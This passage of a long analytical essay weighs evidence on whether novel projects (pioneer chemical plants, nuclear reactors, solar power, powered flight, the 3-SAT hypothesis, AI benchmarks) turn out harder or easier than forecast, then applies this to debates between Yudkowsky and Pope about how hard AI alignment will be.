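The number of new steps predicted output better than the share of the plant that was new. Merrow and colleagues' explanation was that material passes through every step in turn, so one failure can stop the whole plant. Once they accounted for the new steps, the total number of steps made no difference, which suggests that proven steps rarely failed. This supports the argument that a long chain of necessary steps makes a project difficult, but only the untested steps seem to have mattered much.

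### Who would have been surprised

The study supports the first two steps of the argument about surprises, but the plants were harder than expected mainly for people who had accepted the estimates without question.

Suppose the hypothetical plant costs exactly the predicted $173 million. During research, its engineers estimate $100 million. Once a pilot plant has worked and they have improved the project definition from 6 to 3, the formula implies that their estimate will be about $145 million. An owner who believes each estimate will twice find that the plant costs more than expected. A forecaster using the formula would have predicted about $173 million at the start, without knowing which specific problems would raise the cost.

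Unforeseen problems caused much of the cost growth, but people could predict their usual total effect from features that were mostly measurable early. By the law of total expectation, a forecaster who had already allowed for this effect had no reason to expect her estimate to rise, though it could still be badly wrong for a particular plant.

Some firms made a cruder allowance by approving plants with unproven technology only if the forecast return after tax was 25 to 40 percent, which left room for higher costs and lower output. But the estimates did not improve over the roughly 12 years the study covered. Many firms kept no central records, or kept them and never analysed them. When a project went badly, investigators would find the immediate cause and conclude that it wouldn't happen again. They were often right about that fault, but the next new plant had different ones.

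Managers sometimes rejected an estimate as too high and sent it back. The estimators then cut the allowance for problems and chose more hopeful assumptions, and the new figure was usually further from the final cost. Merrow and colleagues left out these reduced estimates, so the averages in their table don't include this source of optimism.

### Technology readiness

Engineers now often describe novelty using technology readiness levels, a scale that runs from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for technology in regular use. Rubin, Berghout and colleagues (2021), in *Toward improved cost guidelines for advanced low-carbon technologies*, matched these levels to the extra money that two American energy bodies recommend adding to estimates for power plant equipment:

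| What engineers have so far | Approximate readiness level | Recommended addition |
|---|---|---|
| A new concept with limited data | 3 | 40% or more |
| Laboratory-scale data | 4 | 30–70% |
| Data from a small pilot plant | 5–6 | 20–35% |
| Experience with full-sized modules | 7–8 | 5–20% |
| Commercial use | 9 | 0–10% |

Rubin and colleagues suggest a further allowance for problems that appear only when engineers combine the parts. The allowance is up to 20 percent for the first commercial project, up to 10 percent for the second and third, up to 5 percent for the fourth and fifth, and zero after that.

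These percentages are professional guidelines, so they don't measure actual overruns, and they may be too low for the earliest stages. An estimate that is 49 percent of the final cost must rise by 104 percent to reach it, while the recommended minimum allowance for a new concept is 40 percent. This comparison is rough, because estimators add a separate allowance for missing details about the site. But a critic who expects an estimate to rise even with all these allowances included needs evidence that they are too small.

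Fusion power forecasters have no earlier plants to learn from. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), Britain's STEP programme instead uses a mixed reference class of ordinary nuclear plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects. Nobody can check whether these projects are similar enough to a fusion plant until someone builds one.

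Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979), in *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, found that the amount of innovation was also one of the main sources of error in estimates for weapons and public works. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported a similar problem in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Some programmes on a fast route for buying weapons, which is supposed to take no more than five years, started with technologies that needed longer to develop, and this delayed the finished weapons. GAO recommended that such programmes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Department of Defense agreed.

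NASA tries to test new technologies early. GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* covers 11 projects that reported critical technologies in 2024. Nine of them had reached technology readiness level 6 by the preliminary design review, meaning that a representative prototype had worked in realistic conditions. A year later, GAO found that cost and schedule performance had generally held steady across the 18 major projects that NASA was building and testing, although four had become more expensive. Engineers can therefore attempt unusual things without every estimate rising every year, but a single year's results don't show that early testing kept the estimates steady, and they leave out any overruns from previous years.

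The age of an industry is a poor guide to how much its projects will overrun. Researchers at Boston University found in 2025 that nuclear plants had the worst overruns of the energy projects they studied, although people have been building them for decades. Balkan Green Energy News' *Investment risk highest for nuclear power, lowest for solar* gives the average nuclear overrun in that study as 102.5 percent, and says the much newer hydrogen and carbon capture projects also had significant overruns and delays. RAND's measures of novelty are more useful here because they describe the plant rather than the industry, and a reactor in an old industry can still have a design that nobody has built before.

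### First units and later ones

If hidden obstacles make the first plant expensive, the second should cost less, because its builders know about them. *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities* (Hess, 1985) found that product costs normally fell at a rate of 20 to 30 percent as firms gained experience, though the rate could be as low as 5 percent or as high as 40. Basic performance problems in innovative plants typically took four or five years to fix.

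*Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compares the first eight AP1000 reactors, designed by the American company Westinghouse, with later ones. A 2006 paper gave an estimate of 42 months from the first structural concrete to commercial operation. Sanmen 1 in China took 113 months, and Vogtle 3 in the American state of Georgia took 124. The approved cost of Vogtle 3 and 4 was about $14 billion, but their owners eventually paid about $31 billion, before adjusting for inflation. The builders had started before the design was finished, and the project needed more than 180 amendments to its licence.

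China began a second series of 11 reactors in 2019. On average, these have reached construction milestones in 48 percent less time than the first Chinese series, and the times vary less between reactors. Only one had been completed when Spangler and colleagues wrote. It was a larger version of the design and took about 65 months, down from 113 but still well over the original 42. The first two reactors at Sanmen cost about $7.3 billion. Estimates for three later Chinese pairs range from $5.6 billion to $6.6 billion, but those reactors are unfinished, so the estimates could rise too.

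Only projections are available for the United States. Vogtle cost about $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity. In a moderate scenario, Spangler and colleagues project that the next two-reactor plant would cost $10,000 per kilowatt, the one after that $7,800 and the fourth $6,200. They call these figures academic and say investors should not rely on them.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, examined five decades of American reactors and found that later plants of a given kind cost more than the first. Much of the increase came from costs other than reactor hardware, such as supervising workers on site. In South Korea, by contrast, later reactors were cheaper. *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, from the American think tank AEI, reports that the country's first commercial reactor cost about $3,500 per kilowatt and that reactors begun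 in 1997 cost $1,690. The cost then rose somewhat, but the latest reactors in the data were still about 40 percent cheaper than the first.

Merrow and colleagues had expected later plants to work much better than the pioneers, but only if the builders waited until the first plant was running, passed on what its operators learned, and avoided unnecessary improvements that would bring new problems. A firm that starts its second plant while the first is still under construction can easily repeat the same mistakes.

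### Projects that nobody finished

Two more AP1000 reactors, at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, were expected to cost $9.8 billion. By 2017 the owners had spent over $9 billion and the projected total had reached up to $24 billion, so they abandoned the project. A list of overruns on completed reactors would include Vogtle, which cost 121 percent more than its approved figure before inflation, but would omit Summer, where the projected overrun was as much as 145 percent.

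The Pioneer Plants Study has the same gap, because a cost ratio can be calculated only for a plant with a final cost. In an earlier phase of the research, RAND had examined ten energy projects, and the estimates for all ten had risen sharply. Only four had led to a finished plant, and three of those performed poorly. The problem is just as serious for weapons. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) found that the most expensive American weapons programmes since 1990 had wasted billions of dollars and often failed to produce anything that soldiers could use. Records of completed projects are therefore weak evidence of how often a new kind of project fails outright, and they probably understate how far costs would have risen if no project had been abandoned.

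Selection also works in the other direction, because firms use their earliest estimates to decide which ideas to pursue, and a high estimate can keep an idea in the laboratory. The seven research-stage estimates in RAND's table are all for plants that were later built, so they are probably lower than the typical estimate at that stage. Some of the gap between 49 and 100 percent may therefore be the optimizer's curse. An investor looking at an approved project should correct for the whole gap, while a researcher estimating the cost of an idea that nobody has yet compared with others may need a smaller correction.

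## Problems that proved easier than experts expected

The dams and chemical plants overran estimates made by people who wanted to build them. Economists, academics and professional forecasters usually have no project to promote when they predict technical progress, and they have sometimes been far too pessimistic. The best evidence of how often this happens comes from collections of past forecasts, because these include predictions that were too optimistic as well as too pessimistic.

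### Solar power costs

Governments plan climate policy partly with computer models that simulate the economy and the energy system together. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020.

| | Fall per year | Cost in 2020 as a share of the cost in 2010 |
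|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77% |
| Limit that no projection reached | 6% | 54% |
| What happened | 15% | 20% |

On average, teams projected that an installation that cost $100 million in 2010 would cost $77 million ten years later. It actually cost about $20 million, and even the most optimistic team had projected more than twice that.

Many of these models use Wright's law, under which a product's cost falls by the same percentage each time the total amount ever made doubles. If that percentage is 20, ten doublings bring a $100 panel down to about $11. The modellers added limits, such as a floor on cost and a cap on how quickly panels could be installed, because a model that accounts for future cost declines may otherwise project panels being built at an absurd rate. But all these limits make projections more pessimistic. Way and colleagues knew of no evidence for the cost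 floors, and real costs have repeatedly fallen below them.

Fear of embarrassment may also have made experts' forecasts too cautious. The climate researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that costs will fall 80 percent in ten years, as the cost of solar power did.

The modellers called their figures projections rather than forecasts because they wanted to compare policies. But in 2010 other researchers used Wright's law without the extra limits to predict the cost of solar power in 2020, and they were much closer than any of the models. They didn't know which improvements manufacturers would find, but the past trend already included the usual effect of such improvements.

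Solar power is a well-known example partly because it became so cheap, so it can't show how forecasts of other technologies turn out. Way and colleagues also describe a test of their trend method on 50 technologies. Researchers made about 6,000 forecasts from the data available at various past dates and compared them with what happened up to 20 years later. The errors were about as large as the method predicted, so these forecasts needed no general allowance for bad surprises.

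The method allows for technologies that don't get cheaper. Way and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted cost of most technologies has stayed roughly the same for as long as records exist. Carbon capture is no cheaper after 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Even solar prices rose in 2021, during a shortage of the polysilicon used in most panels, but they soon fell again. A forecaster who expected every energy technology to get cheaper as solar power did would have been too optimistic about most of them.

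An older audit also found large differences between fields. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel of judges had judged that about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communications came true, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Such an audit can detect only forecasts that were too optimistic, because the list leaves out anything that Kahn and Wiener thought unlikely but that happened anyway.

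### The forecasting tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did allow for misses in both directions. It asked 169 people about threats to humanity and about nearer events that would test their accuracy. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

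Four of them were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

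The four outcomes weren't independent, because the same advances in language models raised all the scores. If the superforecasters were calibrated, the chance of all four happening together could have been as high as 2.3 percent with a single unexpected cause, compared with about 1 in 32,000 if the outcomes had been independent. The superforecasters made a large mistake about AI, but it may have been a single mistake that affected all four forecasts.

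The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, experts expected $3.50, and it cost $7.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Neither general pessimism nor general optimism can explain both sets of errors.

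Two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend, also did better than the typical participant over the 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions suited these rules, because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. It also found no clear link between how accurate people were on these questions and how dangerous they thought the next century would be. The olympiad result is therefore a poor reason to trust either side about the long-term risks of AI.

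### Flight, genomes and proteins

People who argue that experts are too pessimistic usually cite famous mistakes, such as scientists dismissing aeroplanes shortly before the Wright brothers flew. These cases can show how experts come to be too pessimistic, but not how often they are. Suppose experts give each of 200 unsolved problems a 5 percent chance of being solved within ten years, and researchers solve ten. The experts were perfectly calibrated, but a writer who collects only the solved problems will have ten stories about experts who were 95 percent sure and wrong, and nobody will write about the other 190.

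The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in articles between 1901 and 1903 that a practical flying machine was out of reach with known materials and engines. One of his reasons was that doubling every dimension of a machine gives the wings four times the area but makes the machine eight times as heavy. In October 1903 a *New York Times* editorial suggested that success might take one to ten million years. Orville and Wilbur Wright flew 69 days later. Newcomb's geometry was correct, but lift also grows with the square of the speed, and petrol engines were quickly becoming lighter for the power they gave.

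The Wright brothers found flight harder than the published lift figures suggested, though far easier than Simon Newcomb had expected. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from those figures, and Wilbur told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested as many as 200 model wings in it, and found better figures. The next year they made hundreds of glides. They also found no usable theory of propellers and had to work out their own. Their engine, however, gave about 12 horsepower when they had asked for 8, and they used the extra power to carry a stronger frame.

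The Human Genome Project is unusual because it beat its planners' estimate. American agencies began it in 1990 and expected to spend 15 years and $3 billion reading the sequence of human DNA. In 2003 they announced that it was complete, two years early, after spending about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Halfway through, the laboratories had finished only a few percent of the sequence. Faster automated machines sequenced most of the rest. Celera, a private company, also pushed the laboratories to work faster by announcing in 1998 that it would finish within three years.

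The genome the agencies announced in 2003 was missing about 8 percent of its sequence, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't read. The project was two years early by the agencies' own definition of finished, but other researchers didn't fill the gaps until 2022, 17 years after the original deadline.

Proteins are chains of chemical units that carry out most of a cell's functions, and learning to predict their shapes took about half a century. Since 1994, teams have tested their methods in CASP, a contest to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. A prediction that scores about 90 out of 100 is roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement. For the hardest proteins, the best scores were around 40 in 2016. AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, reached nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor reached 87 in 2020. Venki Ramakrishnan,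 a Nobel laureate who studies large molecules in cells, said this advance came decades before many people in the field would have predicted.

Ramakrishnan was describing other people's expectations after the event, which is weaker evidence than a dated forecast. By then DeepMind could train on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured, and each team could use the contest to test how well its method worked on unfamiliar proteins. The problem proved easier than expected for biologists who had given up hope by 2016, though it was harder than expected for those who had hoped for a quick solution in the 1970s.

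### Neural networks that should not have worked

A curve with ten adjustable numbers can be made to pass through ten measurements. It will then also fit the errors in those measurements, so it will probably predict an eleventh badly. Classical learning theory led many specialists to expect the same of large neural networks, which often have more adjustable numbers than training examples. Such a network could memorise its examples and fail on new ones.

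In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained large neural networks on 50,000 photographs with random labels, and the networks memorised every label. When trained with the correct labels, the same kinds of network also recognised most photographs they had never seen. Later experiments found that as a network grows, its errors on new examples can first fall, then rise around the size at which it can just memorise the training set, and then fall again. Specialists who stopped at the middle stage would have seen errors rise with size, as theory had led them to expect.

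The theory was true, but it gave guarantees only for small networks, and many people treated the lack of a guarantee for very large ones as a prediction that they would fail. Training seems to favour the simpler patterns among the many that fit the examples, though researchers still disagree about why. In 2008 Yudkowsky criticised people who expected a network to think merely because it was parallel and complicated like a brain. He was right that this resemblance didn't prove a network would think, but large networks did turn out to be the way to capable AI.

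Ian Goodfellow invented generative adversarial networks in 2014 and got them working with less than a day's work. One network makes pictures, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. In a 2018 exchange with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, Yudkowsky assumed that these networks had not worked on the first try. He argued that complicated recursive schemes for training AI wouldn't either, and that in a world where they did, generative adversarial networks would have too, because that world would have a lower "general Murphy parameter" than ours.

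This doesn't show that Christiano's scheme would work. Yudkowsky claimed that if the scheme worked right away, the networks would too, which is consistent with only the networks working right away. But he had offered the networks as evidence of how often new ideas in the field go wrong, and they turned out to be evidence against his view. By his own reasoning, he should have become at least slightly more hopeful.

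The size of that change is debatable. Goodfellow's first networks made small, blurry pictures, and the method was notoriously unstable when people later used it for larger ones. Sometimes the network that made the pictures kept producing nearly the same one. It took several years to produce convincing photographs of faces. The idea worked on the first try, but the products that people eventually built with it did not.

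### Two surprises in 2026

The problem 3-SAT asks whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. With 30 variables there are about a billion combinations, and each extra variable doubles the number. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a constant above zero. Beame (2024) wrote in *CSE 599I Course Notes* that over 50 years of effort on such problems had barely improved on brute force, and thought it reasonable to conjecture that they really are this hard.

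OpenAI announced an AI's proof that the hypothesis is false on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic soon released its own paper. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow set out the result two days later in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). If we leave out constants and smaller factors, OpenAI's method takes this many steps:

2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

The hypothesis requires the exponent to stay above some fixed fraction of n. Here the fraction is log log n / √(log n), which shrinks towards zero, though extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 when n is 2^16, 1/2 when n is 2^256, and 1/16 when n is 2^65,536.

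By the time Fortnow wrote, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published another, which is 18 pages long according to *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026). Mazor and Pass said the main ideas for their construction were their own, but that ChatGPT had been invaluable for exploring approaches and turning their sketches into formal proofs.

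A short proof doesn't mean that the result was easy to find. O'Donnell, Kintali, Mazor and Pass knew before they began that the hypothesis was false, which nobody had known during the previous 27 years. But experts had missed a short solution, and that should weaken the argument that a problem must be very hard because many able people have failed to solve it. If those people had similar training and tried similar methods, their failures are weaker evidence than independent failures would be. A problem can also be very hard for people but much easier for an AI that can try far more ideas.

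The proof has hardly changed what computers can do. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a problem that large. Fortnow writes on the blog Computational Complexity that the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The experts were wrong about 3-SAT in theory, but the proof doesn't refute the expectation that the problems people need to solve will stay hard.

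The other surprise was ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 and described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to work out the rules and goal of a small game without instructions. To rule out lucky guesses, the foundation checked that a program pressing buttons at random couldn't get past the introductory level in a million steps. People could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent.

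| When | AI system | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading systems | Below 1% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that, in the standard setup, the AI carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning from one request to the next, and the software compresses long conversations. For the November results, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the perfect score with the adapted setup, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the foundation's figure of 70.3 percent for the standard one.

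Some of the benchmark's original difficulty came from the way models were set up to play the games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results from letting an older model keep its reasoning and compress its history. With these two settings, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first level under the official setup. Scores under the standard setup also rose from below 1 percent to 70 percent in eight months, so the change in setup explains only part of the improvement. In September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

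It is less clear whether this was easier than experts expected, because the foundation didn't predict when AI would pass the test. *ARC-AGI-3* did describe machines that adapt efficiently enough to make paradigm-shifting innovations as "still well outside our reach", but a perfect score on a set of games doesn't disprove that. Still, the result shows how quickly an apparently large gap can close.

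### Fusion power and driverless cars

In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. It took until December 2022 for a fusion experiment to release more energy (3.15 megajoules) than its lasers delivered to the fuel (2.05 megajoules), and the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. When governments agreed in 2006 to build the large experimental reactor ITER in France, they planned to switch it on in 2016. Under a 2024 schedule, its research will start in 2034.

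Driverless cars were also late, but by less. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, in part of one American city.

Testing explains much of the delay. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A driverless car that was equally dangerous would have a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 million miles without one, and a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 million. To be 95 percent sure from this evidence alone that its cars are safer than human drivers, a company therefore has to drive them 300 million miles without a fatal crash. If the engineers then change the software substantially, they may have to start again. Simulations help only with dangers that somebody has thought to simulate.

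### What the easy problems have in common

People who think new problems are often easier than experts believe tend to mention four features: cheap trials, a clear measure of success, several ways to succeed, and sceptics who weren't doing the building. The cases support some of these more than others:

| Problem | Cheap, repeated trials | Clear measure of success | Several routes | Whose forecast was wrong |
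|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Modellers |
| Powered flight | Yes, with gliders | Yes | Yes | Scientists, a newspaper and one builder |
| Human genome | Yes | Yes | Yes | The project's planners |
| Protein shapes | Yes | Yes | Yes | People in the field |
| Large neural networks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly theorists |
| Generative adversarial networks | Yes | Partly | Unclear | A critic |
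| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Yes | People in the field |
| Fusion power | No | Yes | Yes | Builders and supporters |
| Driverless cars | Partly | Partly | Yes | Builders |

A clear measure of success seems to help. *ARC-AGI-3* gives two conditions for automating a subject with current AI: enough knowledge of the subject and exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, is much more sceptical about AI but also expects it to do best where answers can be checked. But fusion hasn't been easy, even though researchers have an excellent measure in the energy out compared with the energy in.

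Having several possible approaches also doesn't distinguish the problems that proved easier than expected from those that didn't. Fusion researchers have tried lasers, magnetic rings and several other designs, but all of them face the same obstacle of keeping extremely hot fuel together for long enough.

Some of the sceptics were outsiders, such as Newcomb and the solar modellers, but others worked on the problems themselves. Wilbur Wright was a builder, the genome planners ran the project they were too cautious about, and many believers in the Exponential Time Hypothesis had spent their careers looking for faster methods. Builders did make the over-optimistic forecasts for driverless cars, and Bhabha was not a neutral observer of atomic energy. People who work on a problem can misjudge it in either direction, since failed attempts can make them too pessimistic and the need to raise money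 can make them too optimistic.

The clearest difference between the easy and hard problems in the table is that the easy ones could be tested cheaply. The Wrights spent less than $1,000 on their experiments, while their rival Samuel Langley had $50,000 from the War Department for a machine that fell into the Potomac River on both of its launches in 1903. The brothers could learn in an afternoon that a wing shape was bad, but a fusion team may need ten years and billions of dollars to learn that a reactor design is bad.

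This comparison is only suggestive, because the table includes these cases because of how they turned out. Hydrogen from renewable electricity is a useful check. The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about it, even though its price is easy to measure and factories can mass-produce electrolysers, the machines that split water to make it.

Even when ideas are easy to try, it is also hard to predict how long finding a good one will take. Anyone with a pencil could have tried to find a faster method for 3-SAT at any time since the 1970s, and thousands of people did.

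## Whether the engineering record applies to AI alignment

Alignment researchers can try an idea on today's AI systems within days, much as the Wright brothers could try a new wing. But the idea needs to work on a superintelligence, and nobody has one to test it on. Nobody has tried to align a superintelligence before, so a forecaster who wants a record of past attempts has to use one from another field.

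Both sides accept the first step of the argument about surprises, that any estimate of how hard alignment will be leaves things out. They disagree about whose estimates this affects, whether what is left out is mostly obstacles, and which field alignment resembles.

### Whose mistake it is

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5 percent, objected in a reply to the Bankless interview that Yudkowsky is an outside commentator in his own rocket comparison, not the engineer. The engineer gives reasons A, B and C why the rocket will fly, while Yudkowsky gives reasons Q, R and S why it will fail. Pope argued that the rocket is less likely to fly if one of the engineer's reasons is false, but more likely to fly if one of Yudkowsky's is.

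After typing out the passage, Pope noticed that the mistakes in it could be either Yudkowsky's own or those of people who are optimistic about alignment. Pope accepted the logic if the rocket builder stands for the optimists, because someone who thinks a problem is easy should consider it harder after finding a mistake in her reasoning. But Pope thought Yudkowsky was making a serious error if he was talking about his own mistakes, and from the way Yudkowsky spoke, Pope believed he was.

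A reader of Pope's reply suggested a third interpretation, that new problems are usually harder than people think. Alignment would fit that pattern if Yudkowsky is right, but if the optimists are right, it would be easier than people think, which is unusual. The reader added that this interpretation oddly treats Yudkowsky's expectations as everyone's, and that outside observers quite often overestimate difficulty. The records of dams and chemical plants support this interpretation only if "people" means the developers.

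### The objection in numbers

Suppose a critic is 90 percent sure of a model of AI that gives alignment a 5 percent chance of success. If the model is wrong, she thinks the chance is 30 percent. Her overall estimate is:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.075

If someone refutes the model, only the second case remains, and her estimate rises from 7.5 percent to 30 percent. The refutation can make her more pessimistic only if she gives success less than a 5 percent chance without the model:

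| Chance of success if the model is wrong | Overall estimate | Estimate after someone refutes the model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.5% | 30% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 4.7% | 2% |

Pope could imagine only one way for the last row to describe Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky would have to start by estimating the chance of survival at something like one in a million, then study the subject and find enough encouraging evidence to raise his estimate to one in 10,000. His model would then be his main source of hope, and losing that model would be bad news. Pope saw no sign of this in Yudkowsky's other statements.

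The strongest argument for such a low starting figure is that few designs work. Most ways of putting together metal, fuel and wiring don't make a rocket, so someone who knew nothing about rocketry would give a random arrangement far less than a 5 percent chance of flying. A critic who starts from that probability expects failure with or without her model. The model only describes how the design will fail, and if it is wrong in some arbitrary way, the design will probably still fail.

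Engineers test designs and keep the ones that work rather than choosing at random, so the starting estimate should reflect how often capable teams succeed at new problems. It should also allow for the possibility that someone else's model is right. Pope's estimate of a 5 percent chance of catastrophe implies roughly a 95 percent chance of success. If the critic gives Pope even a one-in-ten chance of being right in the case where her own model is wrong, her estimate of success in that case must be at least 9.5 percent, which is already above 5 percent.

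Yudkowsky had earlier treated mistakes in his model as a source of hope. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), the transcript of an online chat with mostly anonymous guests, he said that he saw no way out through hard work alone, but that people could hope for a miracle that violated some part of his model. He called this a "positive model violation" and wanted to set up a private research team of trusted people who could take advantage of one.

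The word "miracle" misled some readers. It was later clarified to mean a surprise, which could still have a reasonable chance of happening. One reader thought "model violation" meant something stronger than "surprise". Winning the lottery is a surprise, but winning without buying a ticket means having to rethink how lotteries work. The reader added that people understand lotteries far better than the future of AI, so they should expect some violations of their models of AI, both good and bad.

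If alignment can succeed only through a violation of the critic's model, then the chance of success under that model is about zero. Replacing the 5 percent in the example with zero makes her overall estimate 3 percent, and refuting the model multiplies it by ten. Refuting a model that rules out success completely can't lower her estimate, even if she is very pessimistic without the model. If she puts the chance of success without it at 2 percent, her overall estimate is 0.2 percent, and refutation raises it to 2 percent.

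Yudkowsky has at times come close to ruling out that humanity will solve the alignment problem. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes a post from 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky announced that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". He began the post by saying it was obvious that humanity wasn't going to solve the problem.

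Being wrong about something is much weaker than having the wrong model, though, and Pope's objection is less decisive for smaller mistakes. Suppose the critic's model consists of five independent obstacles, and developers have a 55 percent chance of overcoming each. The chance that they overcome all five is 0.55^5, or about 5 percent. She could be wrong in two ways:

| Her mistake | Chance of success |
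|---|---|
| None | 5.0% |
| One of the five obstacles doesn't exist | 9.2% |
| She missed a sixth obstacle of the same kind | 2.8% |

Removing a false obstacle raises her estimate by 4.1 percentage points, and adding a missing one lowers it by 2.3. If she learns that she has made one of these mistakes but not which, she should become more hopeful unless missing obstacles are at least 1.8 times as common as false ones. Yudkowsky may believe that they are, but a critic who believes this should already have accounted for it in her 5 percent estimate.

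### Overlooked solutions

The second step of the argument is that omissions are mostly obstacles. Another reader of Pope's reply explained how a forecaster can easily leave out solutions instead. A forecaster judging how hard it will be to build a spacecraft lists the problems that might come up and tries to think of a solution to each. She may foresee that the heat of re-entry would destroy the ship but not that somebody could invent a better heat-resistant tile, and her estimate will then be too pessimistic.

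Someone replied that Yudkowsky was instead claiming that people rarely solve a technical problem by accident without noticing. For example, it would have been surprising if Thomas Edison had picked tungsten for his light bulb filament without thinking hard about filaments. Tungsten bulbs came decades later. The first reader answered that the comparison still failed, because Yudkowsky had been discussing whether anyone would solve the problem, and people can solve it on purpose.

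The two readers are describing different moments. On the day of a launch, the design is fixed, and an unexpected event is much more likely to spoil the flight than to improve it. A developer about to switch on the first superintelligence would be in this situation. But a forecaster ten years before the launch has to allow for solutions that engineers haven't thought of yet, and so does a critic who predicts today that alignment will fail.

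Yudkowsky believes that overlooked solutions exist. In 2022 he wrote that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example came from neural networks. For decades, most researchers gave each artificial neuron a complicated function that passed training signals poorly through many layers. The function that replaced it just turns negative numbers into zero and works much better. Yudkowsky doubts that people will find the equivalent ideas for alignment in time.

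A third reader thought alignment researchers had already made a breakthrough comparable to the heat-resistant tile. Developers had usually trained a language model on ordinary text first and then on human preferences, but researchers had found a way to use those preferences from the start. The reader thought this made it easier to instil the goals as models became more capable. Another participant disagreed but declined to argue the point there. One promising method is weak evidence about alignment as a whole, because other parts can still fail, just as a spacecraft with good tiles can still have a leaking valve.

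### Rockets, security and machine learning

In April 2023 SpaceX launched Starship, the most powerful rocket anyone had flown, and lost it about four minutes later. Yudkowsky took the failure as a warning about AI. One commenter accepted the comparison for the sake of argument and asked how much more SpaceX would have had to spend to succeed the first time, without testing any rocket of similar size. The commenter thought developers could manage an extra 10 percent, that a doubling would be a real problem, and that a tenfold increase would require a difficult political solution. But SpaceX hadn't made great efforts to avoid a failure, so the loss was little evidence of how much avoiding failure would cost.

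An opponent replied that reliability quickly gets expensive when a design is new and complicated. Even on a generous assumption, cutting the chance of failure from 10 percent to 1 percent would take ten times the money and time. The commenter agreed that nobody could build such a rocket without experiments, but said the argument confused being unable to experiment with being unable to retry. SpaceX could test engines, tanks and smaller rockets as often as it liked before a launch that had to work.

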